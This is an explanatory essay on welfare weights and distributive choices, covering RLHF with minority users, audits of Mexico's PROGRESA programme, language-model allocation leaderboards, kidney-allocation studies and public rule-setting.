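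Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee. It drops the single score and looks for a language model whose answers would win at least half of the comparisons against any other permitted model. But it would also choose X in the example, since X wins 52% of the time, so a method with the best worst-case guarantee can still ignore the 30 users.

RLHF can do much worse when the language model has to stay close to its starting point. Suppose β is 10 and there are three possible answers:

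| Answer | Value to almost everyone | Value to 2 people in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 0 |

The starting model almost never gives answer c, and the limit on drift stops it from learning to, so in effect it chooses between a and b. But nearly all the comparisons were against c, which almost everybody prefers to both. Because a few people love b, it beats c slightly more often than a does. The reward model therefore scores b above a, and the language model learns to give b, although a is worth about 500 times as much on average. A pooled reward can thus favour a tiny minority as well as a majority.

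This case depends on people comparing answers that the language model rarely gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the comparisons match the model's own answers. They see a similar risk in Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by fitting one set of scores to users' comparisons. The leaderboard shows users new and highly ranked chatbots more often, and its ranking may depend heavily on which pairs users see.

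These are worst-case limits, so they don't measure how much average benefit any particular chatbot loses. Distortion, like the price of fairness, uses the plain sum as its standard, so a method with no distortion would always give style Y in the example and leave 70 of the 100 users with nothing.

### Separate rewards for separate groups

According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), a single reward model can fail even with unlimited data, because a formula that describes each person's choices may not describe the choices of a mixed population. Developers can instead train a reward model for each group.

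Chakraborty and colleagues proved that using a single reward imposes a minimum loss on a group, and that this minimum rises as the group becomes smaller or its preferences more unusual. Their alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, first sorts users into groups by repeatedly assigning each user to the reward model that best explains their choices and retraining each reward model on its own users. It then trains the language model, each round raising the score of whichever group currently has the lowest.

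In a small test with film reviews, 80% of the preference data favoured positive answers and 20% favoured short ones. With a single reward, the language model's answers became very positive but too long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced answers that were both positive and short. However, the two preferences were easy to reconcile because one answer can satisfy both, which isn't possible when users want opposite things.

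For a larger test, Chakraborty and colleagues used a language model with 7 billion parameters and had GPT-4, another language model, simulate the users. The table shows how often a single reward model correctly predicted which answer a user would prefer.

| Majority users per minority user | Correct for the majority | Correct for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 | 72% | 45% |
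| 10 | 72% | 42% |

Once the majority was twice as large, the reward model did no better than a coin toss for the minority.

They also measured how often each trained language model's answers beat those of the original model, using 50 test prompts and GPT-4 as the judge. For one pair of groups, MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. A model trained with a single reward, learned from ten majority users for every minority user, won 55% and 45%. But MaxMin-RLHF had learned from equal numbers of both groups, so it is fairer to compare it with a single-reward model that had too, which won 56% and 52%. MaxMin-RLHF's advantage over this version was 8 percentage points for one of the six groups in the experiment and between 1 and 3 points for the other five. Because the test used few prompts and the users were simulated, this is weak evidence of a benefit to real minorities.

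The method also requires identifying which group is worst off, and comparisons alone can't show that. Adding 10 to all of one group's scores leaves every prediction about its choices unchanged. If a developer added 10 to the minority's scores, the majority would always seem worse off, and training would serve only the majority.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows more generally that only an affine combination of rewards, a form of weighted sum, leads to the same best language model for every set of scores consistent with the comparisons. This is because, as with Ana and Ben, adding up welfare doesn't require a common zero, but finding the worst-off person does. A developer may therefore end up with a sum for mathematical convenience, as the researchers on privacy did, and would still have to choose the weights.

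According to *MPO* (2025), another obstacle is that MaxMin-RLHF and methods that balance several rewards take a lot of computation, because they require several reward models, and that training can become unstable when the objectives compete. The paper proposes combining the different preferences in a later step instead.

### Does personalisation remove the conflict?

A chatbot could avoid choosing between users by answering each of them differently. Chakraborty and colleagues mention research that tunes separate language models to individual people's rewards. In the example, giving X to the 70 users and Y to the other 30 raises the average gain to 1.9, compared with 1.2 for Y alone. Nobody loses, because giving one person a detailed answer doesn't prevent another from getting a summary. Where a system can personalise its answers, doing so is better than any formula for trading one group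 off against the other.

But the chatbot has to know which style each person wants. Gölz and colleagues consider it hopeless to sort users into groups when the data don't identify them and each may have made only one comparison. A chatbot that remembers months of conversation can do better, but its mistakes may still fall mainly on one group. Correct guesses are then the scarce good, as correct predictions were for the voice assistant. Suppose the chatbot guesses correctly for 95% of the 70 users and half of the 30. The average gain is 1.27, hardly better than giving everyone Y, and the 30 users gain an average of 2 each instead of 4.

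New users have no history to learn from, so somebody must choose a default, which many people never change. If the developer chooses summaries because most people prefer them, newcomers who need detailed instructions get summaries too, and some may leave before the chatbot learns what they want. A school that publishes one set of answers on its website can't personalise them at all.

Personalisation also doesn't create more capacity. If a company can pay for 1,000 hours of feedback and an hour improves the chatbot more in English than in Welsh, maximising the total improvement may leave Welsh speakers with nothing, as it left Ben. A small model may also be unable to serve every group well, even if it knows what each one wants. Rosenfeld and Xu write that research on aligning language models has largely overlooked limited capacity and users' choice of which model to use. Competition could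 help Welsh speakers if another company served them better, but the first company would then get even less feedback from them.

The conflict is hardest to avoid when an answer affects someone other than the user. In the jailbreak test, a reward model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time. A chatbot tailored to someone who wants such answers would satisfy that person but harm others. If only the user's preferences count, everyone else affected has a weight of zero. A developer who wants to give them some weight must decide how much of the user's satisfaction to give up, and can't settle that from users' comparisons of answers.

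## Can the hidden values be read off the allocations?

Organisations rarely publish the welfare weights behind their decisions, but outsiders can often find out who got what. If they also know how much each person stood to gain, they can try to infer the weights by solving an inverse problem, which means looking for the weights under which the observed allocation would be the best available.

A choice reveals more about the hidden weights when it goes against the size of the gains. Suppose a charity has one grant to give, and an applicant from group P would gain 6 from it while an applicant from group Q would gain 3. If the charity puts P first, 6 times P's weight must be more than 3 times Q's, so P's weight is more than half of Q's. The charity could favour P, treat the groups equally or even favour Q a little. If it puts Q first, Q's weight must be more than twice P's.

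Further applicants narrow the range. Suppose three people from group Q apply, and the charity gives each of them a weight of 1.

| Applicant from Q | Gain | Place in the ranking | What this implies about P's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | Below P | More than 0.5 |
| Second | 5 | Above P | Less than 0.83 |
| Third | 8 | Above P | Less than 1.33 |

P's weight must lie between 0.5 and 0.83, so the charity favours group Q. Someone who saw only the first comparison might have guessed that it favours group P.

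This works only if the three applicants from Q gain different amounts but have the same weight. If the charity could give every applicant a separate weight, any ranking would fit some set of weights.

### From tax schedules to household rankings

The method grew out of research on income tax. François Bourguignon and Amedeo Spadaro in 2012, and Nathaniel Hendren in 2020, used the losses from moving money to people at different incomes to infer how much weight governments give to money for each group. Suppose a government could take another pound from high earners, but only 60p would reach low earners because the higher tax would discourage work. If the government thinks its present taxes are exactly right, it must value a pound for a low earner at about 1.67 times a pound for a high earner. This reverses Okun's leaky-bucket exercise, which starts with people's values and asks how much loss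 they would accept. In 2016, Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva generalised the weights so that they could also reflect popular ideas of fairness.

These studies of tax deal with one characteristic, income before tax, and one outcome, what people can spend afterwards. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, extend the approach to policies that use many characteristics and affect several outcomes. Their method has three parts:

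1. They use a randomised trial to estimate how much the policy would change each outcome for each household, given the household's characteristics.
2. They write the value of serving a household as its welfare weight × (the weighted sum of its gains + a fixed value for being served at all).
3. They find the weights on households and outcomes that make the actual ranking most likely.

The last part allows for random error in the ranking. A household with a higher value is more likely to rank above the others. The probabilities come from the same kind of formula that reward models use for pairs of answers, extended to a long list.

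To tell gains and weights apart, the researchers need characteristics that affect how much a household gains but not how much its gain counts. In their example, these include a household's number of women aged 20 to 34 and number of men aged 55 or over. Two households might be alike in income, size and everything else the policy could plausibly favour, yet gain different amounts because their members differ in age and sex. If the household that gains more tends to rank higher in such pairs, the policy appears to value the gain.

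Analysts who can't name any such characteristics can still fix some of the weights and estimate the rest. For example, they could assume that every household's gain counts equally and estimate the weights on health and schooling that best explain the ranking.

### An audit of PROGRESA

Björkegren and colleagues tested the method on PROGRESA, a programme Mexico launched in 1997 to give cash to poor households. The payments averaged 197 pesos a month, about $20 at the time, and depended on school attendance and visits to a doctor. Officials ranked households by a poverty score that drew on characteristics such as occupation, housing materials and whether people spoke an indigenous language.

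The government phased the programme in at random. Of the 506 villages in the evaluation, 320 joined in 1998 and the other 186 waited until 2000, so researchers could compare households with and without the money. On average, the programme raised spending on consumption by about 16% and slightly reduced the number of days young children were ill. It had little effect on missed school days.

The table shows how the ranking changed with each characteristic and which welfare weights remain after the analysis accounts for gains. It also gives the weights implied by a revised score from 2003 and those that Mexican residents favoured in a 2023 survey. All the figures are logarithms, so zero means the characteristic makes no difference.

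| Characteristic | Priority in 1999 | Implied weight, 1999 | Implied weight, 2003 | Residents' weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.61 | −0.17 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Income (logarithm) | −0.24 | −0.19 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Each extra household member | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.01 | −0.73 | −0.42 | −0.07 |

In *The hidden values in government policy decisions*, a summary for a general audience, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) describe the first figure as indigenous households ranking about 60% higher. Indigenous households also gained much more from the programme, especially in consumption, so their higher ranking need not reflect favouritism. With those gains taken into account, the ranking implies that a given benefit to an indigenous household counted about 16% less than the same benefit to an otherwise similar household.

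If the ranking were recalculated with every household's gains counted equally and the same weights on outcomes, the priority for indigenous households would be 1.99 instead of 0.61. The programme put them ahead of other households, but not as far ahead as their gains alone would have.

The weights on income and education kept the same sign. Doubling a household's income reduced its implied weight by about 12%. The researchers measured consumption in logarithms, which already made a poorer household's pesos count for more, so this reduction may seem small next to the income weights in cost-benefit analysis. A household's weight fell by about half if its head had finished middle school.

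There is good evidence that larger gains explain much of the priority for indigenous households, but weaker evidence that the policy put them at a disadvantage. The 95% confidence interval for their weight, −0.225 to −0.042, excludes zero. However, the weight becomes positive if the analysis measures consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, or if it uses only whether each household was eligible, not its place in the ranking. In both cases the weight is still smaller, relative to the other weights, than the ranking alone would suggest.

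The conclusion also changed between versions. The abstract of *(Machine) Learning what Policymakers Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2021) emphasised that gains differed by income and age. A 2022 draft concluded that indigenous households had received a lower weight, but the published paper concludes only that they did not receive a higher one.

Choosing between pesos and logarithms changes who appears to gain more. Suppose one household spends 100 pesos and would gain 20, while another spends 200 and would gain 30. The first gains more as a percentage, and the second gains more in pesos. If a policy gives the first household priority, an analyst who uses percentages learns only that its weight is at least three quarters of the other's. An analyst who uses pesos concludes from the same decision that its weight is at least one and a half times the other's, and so reports a clear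 preference for the poorer household.

### What did PROGRESA value besides money?

The researchers estimate that about 55% of the programme's value came from giving households the money, whatever they did with it, about 45% from the increase in consumption, and less than 1% from changes in health and schooling. This looks odd for a programme whose official aims included improving poor children's health and education.

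However, households decided for themselves how to use the cash. If a mother spends some of it on shoes and saves the rest, a planner who agrees with her priorities has no reason to prefer one use over the other. The weight on an outcome therefore shows only how much more the planner values it than the household does. A planner who cares about children's illness but trusts parents' judgement could have a weight near zero on it. The estimate of this weight is also imprecise, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.56.

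The large weight on consumption suggests that the programme's designers valued it more than households did, which economists call paternalism. Björkegren and colleagues suggest this may be because the designers worried about parents spending too little on their children.

The 429 Mexican residents surveyed also supported some paternalism, and they valued children's health more than the programme's allocations implied. They gave indigenous households a slightly higher weight than others, whereas the 1999 score implied a lower one. They answered more than 20 years after officials designed the score, so the gap may partly reflect a change in attitudes. The 2003 revision was meant to give more priority to older and smaller households, but it also brought the weight on indigenous households close to the one the residents later gave.

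The audit can also be run forwards, by choosing values and seeing which households they would favour. A version of PROGRESA that aimed only to reduce missed school days would have put richer households first, while one that aimed only to raise consumption would have given more priority to poorer and indigenous households. Large changes in who is served can make little difference to the averages. Compared with the actual ranking, the schooling version would have cut missed days from 0.169 to 0.146 per child each month, and the consumption version would have raised average consumption by about 1.6%.

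### Do the poorest gain the most?

Many anti-poverty programmes target the poorest households, often with a proxy means test, which estimates how poor a household is from things that are easy to check. Targeting the poorest is a good way to maximise total benefit only if they also gain the most.

Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, studied a Kenyan programme in which a non-governmental organisation gave people cash. They used machine learning to predict how deprived each household was and how much it would gain, then compared targeting by deprivation with targeting by impact. They conclude that choosing households only by deprivation is unattractive under standard welfare functions unless the planner is extremely redistributive.

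Suppose one household lives on $1 a day and another on $2. A transfer would raise daily spending by 5 cents if it went to the first household and by 20 cents if it went to the second. Under the formula with inequality aversion α, each extra cent counts about 2^α times as much for the poorer household. Since the richer household would gain four times as much, a planner would help the poorer one first only if α were about 2 or more.

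A charity that puts the poorer household first may be averse to inequality, or it may just be wrong about which household would gain more. Asking what it expected each household to gain would help to distinguish the two explanations.

The Kenyan result doesn't mean that anti-poverty programmes in general should stop targeting the poorest. In PROGRESA, poorer households tended to gain more in consumption, so for that outcome there was less conflict between targeting the poorest and targeting those who would gain most. The Kenyan result also depends on good predictions of who will gain. In a 2022 version of the study, Haushofer and colleagues show that a planner using simpler prediction models could reach different conclusions from the same programme.

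### Giving language models something to hand out

Researchers have started to ask the same question about language models by giving them something scarce to allocate. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Each model handed out questions, one at a time, to 12 smaller language models that differed in ability. The study treats the questions as jobs, so a recipient that gets more of them counts as better off.

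The 63 simulations each had 50 questions on mathematics or general knowledge. When a recipient answered wrongly, the allocator could pass the question to another, so a simulation lasted about 100 rounds. Shi and colleagues chose questions that the same recipients tended to answer well, so sharing the work more evenly lowered the return.

The researchers measured fairness as one minus the Gini coefficient of the number of jobs each recipient got, so 1 means all recipients got the same number. Efficiency was the number of correct answers relative to their cost, which depended on the length of the answers. The overall score is fairness multiplied by efficiency. The table shows some of the results, along with those of three simple rules they ran for comparison.

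| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (highest-scoring model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Kimi-K2 (fairest model) | 0.637 | 47.61 | 28.48 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS (most efficient model) | 0.446 | 69.46 | 28.06 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Whoever has had the fewest jobs | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
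| Recipients with the best returns so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

Choosing at random scored higher than 15 of the 20 models. The rule that aimed at equal numbers of jobs and the rule that aimed at high returns both scored higher than all 20.

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a strong utilitarian orientation, because they accept a lot of inequality for the sake of efficiency, but the results make this doubtful. An allocator that used the fewest-jobs rule in a random 60% of the simulations and the best-returns rule in the other 40% could expect an average fairness of about 0.68 and an average efficiency of about 72, better than every model on both measures.

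If a mixture of simple rules beats a model on both measures, no positive weights on fairness and efficiency would make the model's results the best available. Low fairness is then weak evidence that a model prefers efficiency, since a utilitarian would have got much closer to 122. The models may instead have been bad at the task. They could look back at only the three most recent turns, whereas the best-returns rule tracked how every recipient had performed. Shi and colleagues also found that some of the models ranked highest for general conversation relied too much on the recipients' initial ratings and too little on their results.

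### The values in the leaderboard's own score

Multiplying fairness by efficiency is a distributive choice too. In the original tutor example, every hour costs the same, so total points can stand in for efficiency. The leaderboard's formula would then score the splits as follows:

| Hours for Ana | Hours for Ben | Fairness | Total points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0.5 | 36 | 18 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.75 | 30 | 22.5 |
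| 6 | 6 | 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.75 | 18 | 13.5 |

The even split of hours scores highest, as it did under the Nash product. A school that followed maximin and brought both pupils 9 points would score lowest of the four, below one that left Ben with nothing. This is because the formula measures fairness by the hours pupils receive, not by how much they learn.

Shi and colleagues defend multiplication on the grounds that an allocator can't get a high score by pursuing one goal and ignoring the other. Many people would agree with that aim, but the formula doesn't achieve it, since the best-returns rule scored higher than every model despite a fairness of only 0.25. Anyone who thinks the largest total is best would rank the models by efficiency alone, which would put Hunyuan-TurboS first. The leaderboard shows how well models meet one standard, so a low rank doesn't mean that a model distributes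 welfare badly by every standard.

### Choosing between kidney patients

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared nine language models with people who had answered the same questions in three earlier studies. Each question described two patients who needed the only available kidney. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

One set of 14 questions described patients by age, drinking habits and number of dependants. When the patients differed only in age or only in drinking, the models mostly agreed with the majority of people, who preferred younger patients and lighter drinkers. The models agreed less with the majority about dependants. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependants, unlike most people.

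Agreement on one characteristic at a time shows little about how judges weigh characteristics against each other. Two judges may both prefer young patients and light drinkers, yet disagree about whether to choose a young heavy drinker or an old light drinker. Another experiment tested such conflicts with eight types of patient, who were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and were healthy or in remission from skin cancer. The researchers compared the choices of 289 people on all 28 pairs with those from 30 runs of each model.

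People generally put age ahead of drinking, while many of the models put drinking ahead of age. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, whatever the patients' age and health. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. People were more flexible, sometimes preferring an older patient if the younger one both drank heavily and had had cancer.

A judge who always chooses the younger patient acts as if nothing else in the test could outweigh age. The test therefore gives a lower limit on the weight the judge puts on age, but no upper limit. A case with a smaller age gap or a larger difference in health would be needed to find out whether the judge would ever choose the older patient.

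A third comparison used questions that had divided people in an earlier study. The models matched human answers closely when one patient was better on every characteristic, but often differed when characteristics conflicted. The models gave more weight than people did to the years a patient would gain and the hours the patient would work afterwards, and less to time on the waiting list and obesity.

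The study doesn't separate welfare weights from gains, so the models' preferences can't simply be read as welfare weights. Someone might choose a 30-year-old over a 70-year-old because the younger patient would gain more years of life, or because the older one has already had a fair share of life. They might pass over a heavy drinker because the transplant seems more likely to fail, or because they blame the patient. The results are closer to the first column of the PROGRESA table, which shows who gets priority, than to the second, which gives possible reasons. Asking the judges to estimate each patient's benefit as well would bring the study nearer to a proper audit.

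The human answers aren't a standard for correct allocation either. According to ETV Bharat's *Who Gets The Kidney?* (2026), they came from research participants with no specified medical training. Dickerson and colleagues add that most participants came from Western, educated and relatively rich populations, and that real allocation involves medical and legal constraints that the questions leave out.

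### Judges who won't toss a coin

The models were also much more consistent than the people. Across the 14 questions, the less common answer made up 17.3% of human responses, but only 0.2% to 6.2% for the eight models in the researchers' table. When the researchers added the option of tossing a coin, people used it fairly evenly across the questions. The models rarely used it, although Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the others.

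An auditor can learn about the weights from a decision to toss a coin. If someone is indifferent between patients who would gain 6 and 3 years, they must give each year for the second patient about twice the weight of a year for the first. A firm choice only sets a limit on the ratio between the weights. Inconsistent choices also help, as they do when users compare chatbots' answers, because how often someone picks each option indicates how strongly they prefer it. An auditor therefore learns less about the strength of a model's preferences if it always gives the same firm answer.

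One could object that it is unfair to compare a single model with a population. The 289 people's answers could vary because they disagree with each other, even if each person has firm and consistent views. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would consult one model repeatedly, so its answers would replace a range of human judgements with a single view. This is a good reason to worry about using one model everywhere, but it doesn't show that the model's view is worse than a typical person's.

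The researchers then trained four smaller models on 3,960 choices by 132 people and tested them on further choices by the same people. Qwen-3-14B did best, with its accuracy rising from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree trained on the same choices. When the data included coin tosses, the trained models began to choose them too, but mostly in cases where people had not. They missed more than three quarters of the cases in which people had tossed a coin.

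So a few thousand examples can change which patients a model favours, and an audit of one version may not apply to the next. The leaderboard and the kidney study both tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their results may not describe current models.

### Other ways to get the weights wrong

An analyst can mistake an unmeasured benefit for a preference. Suppose the charity gave its grant to an applicant from group Q who would gain 3, instead of one from group P who would gain 6. The analyst would conclude that Q's weight was more than twice P's. But if the grant would also let the applicant from Q care for a parent, a benefit worth another 4, the total gain would be 7, and equal weights would explain the decision. The PROGRESA audit covers consumption, children's illness and missed school. It leaves out long-term investments, although other researchers have found that households invested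 part of the money.

Benefits to other people cause a similar problem. Households in PROGRESA gave or lent some of their money to neighbours who didn't qualify. If some households share more than others, helping them does more good beyond their own gains. The trial could measure only the average effect of sharing, so the audit can't correct for these differences.

Correlated characteristics are also hard to separate. If a policy discriminates by race and the analyst leaves race out, the audit may instead show a preference about income, because income and race are correlated. Including both may not solve the problem if they are too closely correlated for the analyst to separate their effects. Björkegren and colleagues recommend including both the characteristics that people think should count and those that might reveal bias.

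Some characteristics are missing from the data. For example, officials may recognise that a family is in particular need for reasons that no survey records. If these families also tend to spend more of the money on food, the audit could wrongly conclude that the policy values food.

The estimates of who gains are uncertain. If the applicant from Q would gain somewhere between 1 and 5, choosing that applicant over the one who would gain 6 implies that Q's weight is more than 1.2 times P's if the gain is 5, and more than 6 times P's if it is 1. Errors can also make a ranking that closely follows people's true gains look unrelated to the estimated ones, and the analyst will then attribute too much of the ranking to favouritism. Björkegren and colleagues repeated their analysis with a more flexible prediction method and with a correction for this kind of error, and got similar results.

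Small changes in the instructions can also change how language models allocate. When Shi and colleagues limited models to a one-sentence explanation, DeepSeek-V3's fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening ten of the models with penalties for inequality raised their fairness by an average of 0.08 and reduced their efficiency by about 6. In the kidney study, replacing "flip a coin" with options such as "both patients deserve the kidney" changed how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash avoided choosing. An auditor can report how a model allocates under particular instructions, but would need to test many versions of the instructions before calling the result the model's values.

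Even with perfect data, several sets of weights may fit. The charity's ranking is consistent with any weight for P between 0.5 and 0.83. PROGRESA's ranking covers 7,767 households, or about 30 million pairs, which narrows the range a great deal. But to get a single figure for each weight, the researchers must also assume how the weights combine and what form the errors take. If a hospital publishes only who received treatment, outsiders have much less information from which to infer its weights.

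Comparing two rules is usually safer than judging one on its own. The 1999 and 2003 versions of PROGRESA's score imply weights of −0.17 and 0.06 for indigenous households, both based on the same estimates of who gains. An error in those estimates could shift both weights in the same direction, so the increase between them may be more reliable than either figure alone. Analysts can compare rules this way before anyone adopts one, if they have a trial or similar evidence about who would benefit. Björkegren and colleagues suggest, for example, that a local organisation could audit a proposed vaccine distribution plan and take the results to a public hearing.

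## How should a distributive choice be made and written down?

The values in a rule are easiest to identify before anyone uses the rule. An organisation that writes down its distributive choice saves outsiders the work of an audit and gives the people affected something specific to dispute. There are several ways to write the choice down, and each leaves something out.

### Stating weights or a value of α

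*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) scores a way of governing data as a weighted sum of its efficiency, the welfare of the least advantaged and people's capabilities. This simple formula "does not decide anything". It is meant to show that every evaluation already has weights, usually 1 for efficiency and 0 for everything else. A ministry that published those weights would have to justify giving none to the least advantaged or to people's capabilities.

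People still can't tell from published weights what they will get. If the school announces that Ben's points count double, he gets nothing in the original tutor example, where he needs a weight of 3, but he gets 4 hours in the example with diminishing returns.

By stating a value of α, the school commits to weighting each pupil according to how well that pupil does. But a high α can also make stated weights almost irrelevant. Suppose that, in the original example, the school gives Ana's points five times the weight of Ben's. This cuts Ben's time from 6 hours to 2 at α = 1, but by only 24 minutes at α = 10. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proves more generally that if only one allocation is best for the worst-off person, a strong enough aversion to inequality selects it whatever positive weights people have.

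Engineers often start from a ready-made fairness index. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) warns that such an index may contain assumptions its users never intended, and may ignore how differently people benefit from the same resource. It recommends first describing how people benefit, then deriving the formula from stated principles.

### Floors and strict priorities

The school could maximise the total while guaranteeing each pupil at least 6 points. Parents will understand this rule more easily than α. In the original example, Ben would get 6 hours.

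A floor specifies the minimum everyone gets, but not how much guaranteeing it lowers the total. Ben needs an hour to gain a point, and Ana would have gained 3 in that hour, so each point he gains lowers the total by 2. If Ben gained only 0.6 points an hour, meeting the floor would take all 12 hours, 10 for him and 2 for Ana. If he learned any more slowly, the school couldn't meet the floor, so it also needs a rule for that case.

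The school must also say what the floor measures. Manski points out that when a treatment works better for some groups than for others, a health service can't equalise both treatment rates and health outcomes. Likewise, the school can give Ana and Ben equal hours or equal gains, but not both.

A strict order of priorities determines which goal wins when two conflict, but makes it easy to overlook how rarely the later goals matter. If the school first maximises the lowest gain and then the total, the first step leaves only the split with 9 points each, so the total has no effect on the choice. The second goal has an effect only if the school can fully meet the first, such as "everyone gains at least 6 points", and the strict order is then equivalent to setting a floor.

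### Looking at the frontier first

Few people know their own α. They may find it easier to choose from a list of efficient outcomes, which economists call the frontier. This is the relevant part of it for the example with diminishing returns:

| Hours for Ana and Ben | Ben's gain | Total | Total lost per extra point for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 3 | 15 | 87 | |
| 8 and 4 | 18 | 86 | 0.33 |
| 7 and 5 | 20 | 83 | 1.5 |
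| 6 and 6 | 21 | 78 | 5 |

A head teacher who has never heard of a welfare function can see that the first move towards Ben gives up little and the last gives up a lot.

Rolf and colleagues trace such a frontier for organisations that care about both profit and public welfare. They give welfare a weight between 0 and 1, give profit the remaining weight, select everyone whose weighted score is positive, and repeat for each weight. They applied the method to about 40,000 videos that YouTube had recommended, using data on popularity and "social health". Average quality could rise substantially for an almost negligible loss of engagement, which a manager who saw only the version with the most engagement would not know.

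A frontier shows only the goals on its axes. Rolf and colleagues measure welfare as a plain sum, so two policies at the same point on the curve could benefit very different people. Their frontier also gets worse when predictions are poor, so some of the apparent conflict between profit and welfare may come from a lack of good data.

### Capacity and the size of each award

So far the school has considered only private lessons. Suppose it taught Ana and Ben together, and each learned two thirds as fast as alone. In the original example, 12 joint hours would bring Ana 24 points and Ben 8, compared with 18 and 6 from 6 private hours each. No value of α could have produced this gain for both, because α only affects which of the available options is chosen.

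Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, treat the number of people served, the size of each award and the data collected as choices. They simulated a cash programme using survey data from 4,694 Ethiopian households. The programme could rank only the households it had surveyed. Each survey cost about $13 and each transfer cost $100. In their starting scenario, the programme had data on 20% of households and enough money for transfers to 5%.

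The best use of the next dollar depended on the objective. To reach as many poor households as possible, the planner did best to expand surveys and transfers together. When the researchers valued each transfer with the α formula at α = 3, most of a small budget went to surveys first.

The reason is that the count treats all poor households alike. A household living on $500 a year and one living on $1,000 are both below the poverty line of $3 a day, and reaching either adds one to the count. But at α = 3 the transfer does about seven times as much good in the poorer household, so telling the two apart is worth a good deal of money.

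The size of the payment also mattered. With data on 20% of households, the planner did the most good by making larger payments to fewer people when the budget was small, and smaller payments to more people when it was large. The sudden switch between these strategies disappeared once the planner could also buy more data, so it isn't a general rule.

In a second simulation, on German job seekers, most of the value of prediction came from records of their past dealings with the employment agency. Once those records were used, helping more people was a better investment than improving the predictions further, under the costs the researchers assumed. They also cite a study of Wisconsin schools, where early-warning systems could deliver much of their value without predicting each pupil's risk. A committee that spends a year on the ranking formula may therefore be working on a decision that matters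 less than how many people to help.

### Choosing in public: American kidneys

Someone still has to choose a point on the frontier. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) observes that the technique used to train a model doesn't determine who makes that choice. For example, developers who train a model to follow written principles can take those principles from moral theory or ask everyone affected what they should be.

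American kidney policy is a long-running attempt at the second approach. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) began a full review in 2003, with public hearings. The next year its board asked the reviewers to consider ranking patients by how many years of life a transplant would add. The OPTN held a public forum on the idea in Dallas in 2007 and asked for written comments in 2008.

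The proposal was not adopted. The federal government warned that the proposal would break age discrimination laws, according to an editorial in the Butler Eagle, a Pennsylvania newspaper. A milder plan followed that matched long-lasting kidneys with patients likely to live long. Its estimated benefit was 8,380 extra years of life from one year's transplants. The bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross told Newsday that this plan was also age discrimination, since many people in their 50s and 60s could live another 20 years with a good kidney.

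OPTN approved a version of the milder plan in 2013, and it took effect in December 2014. The 20% of kidneys likely to last longest go first to the 20% of adult patients likely to live longest, and waiting time counts for much more in the rest of the system. The plan therefore maximises benefit in only one part of the queue, whereas the UK's liver scheme uses a benefit score to decide most offers. It's hard to say how much the public debate achieved, because the legal warning might have been enough on its own.

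OPTN has since worked on replacing its categories with one composite score. One expected benefit, according to OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Committee Update*, is that people can see how much weight each attribute carries. Analysts at MIT used the frontier method to show the committee how different priorities related to outcomes before it selected policies for further modelling (OPTN, 2025).

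The goals then changed in September 2023, when the board told the committee to reduce the number of kidneys that go unused and the number allocated out of sequence, according to OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Update, Summer 2024* (2024). Visible weights don't guarantee an open process either. One commenter on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* complained that a change to the lung score was made without the usual public consultation and despite the lung committee's unanimous opposition.

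### Voting on redistribution rules

Public consultation is slow, and the people who take part may not be typical. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tried using votes as the objective.

Groups of four played an investment game. Each round, one player got 10 coins and the other three each got the same amount, which was 10 or fewer. Everyone could put coins into a common fund, which grew by 60% before being shared out according to a rule. The table shows three such rules when the richer player puts in 5 of 10 coins and the others each put in their 2 coins.

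| Rule | Richer player gets | Each of the others gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins put in | 8 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the share of one's own coins put in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The researchers trained neural networks to imitate earlier players, then trained an AI to find the rule that would win the most votes from those networks. Next, 2,508 new players played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under one of the three others, then voted for one of the two. The AI's rule won 66.2% of votes against equal shares, 60.8% against the second rule and 54.5% against the third. In the most unequal groups, it got 47.4% against the third rule, so it had no reliable lead there.

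The winning rule was close to the third one, except that it paid almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins. It also won 62.4% of the votes against human referees whom the researchers had trained and paid to win votes.

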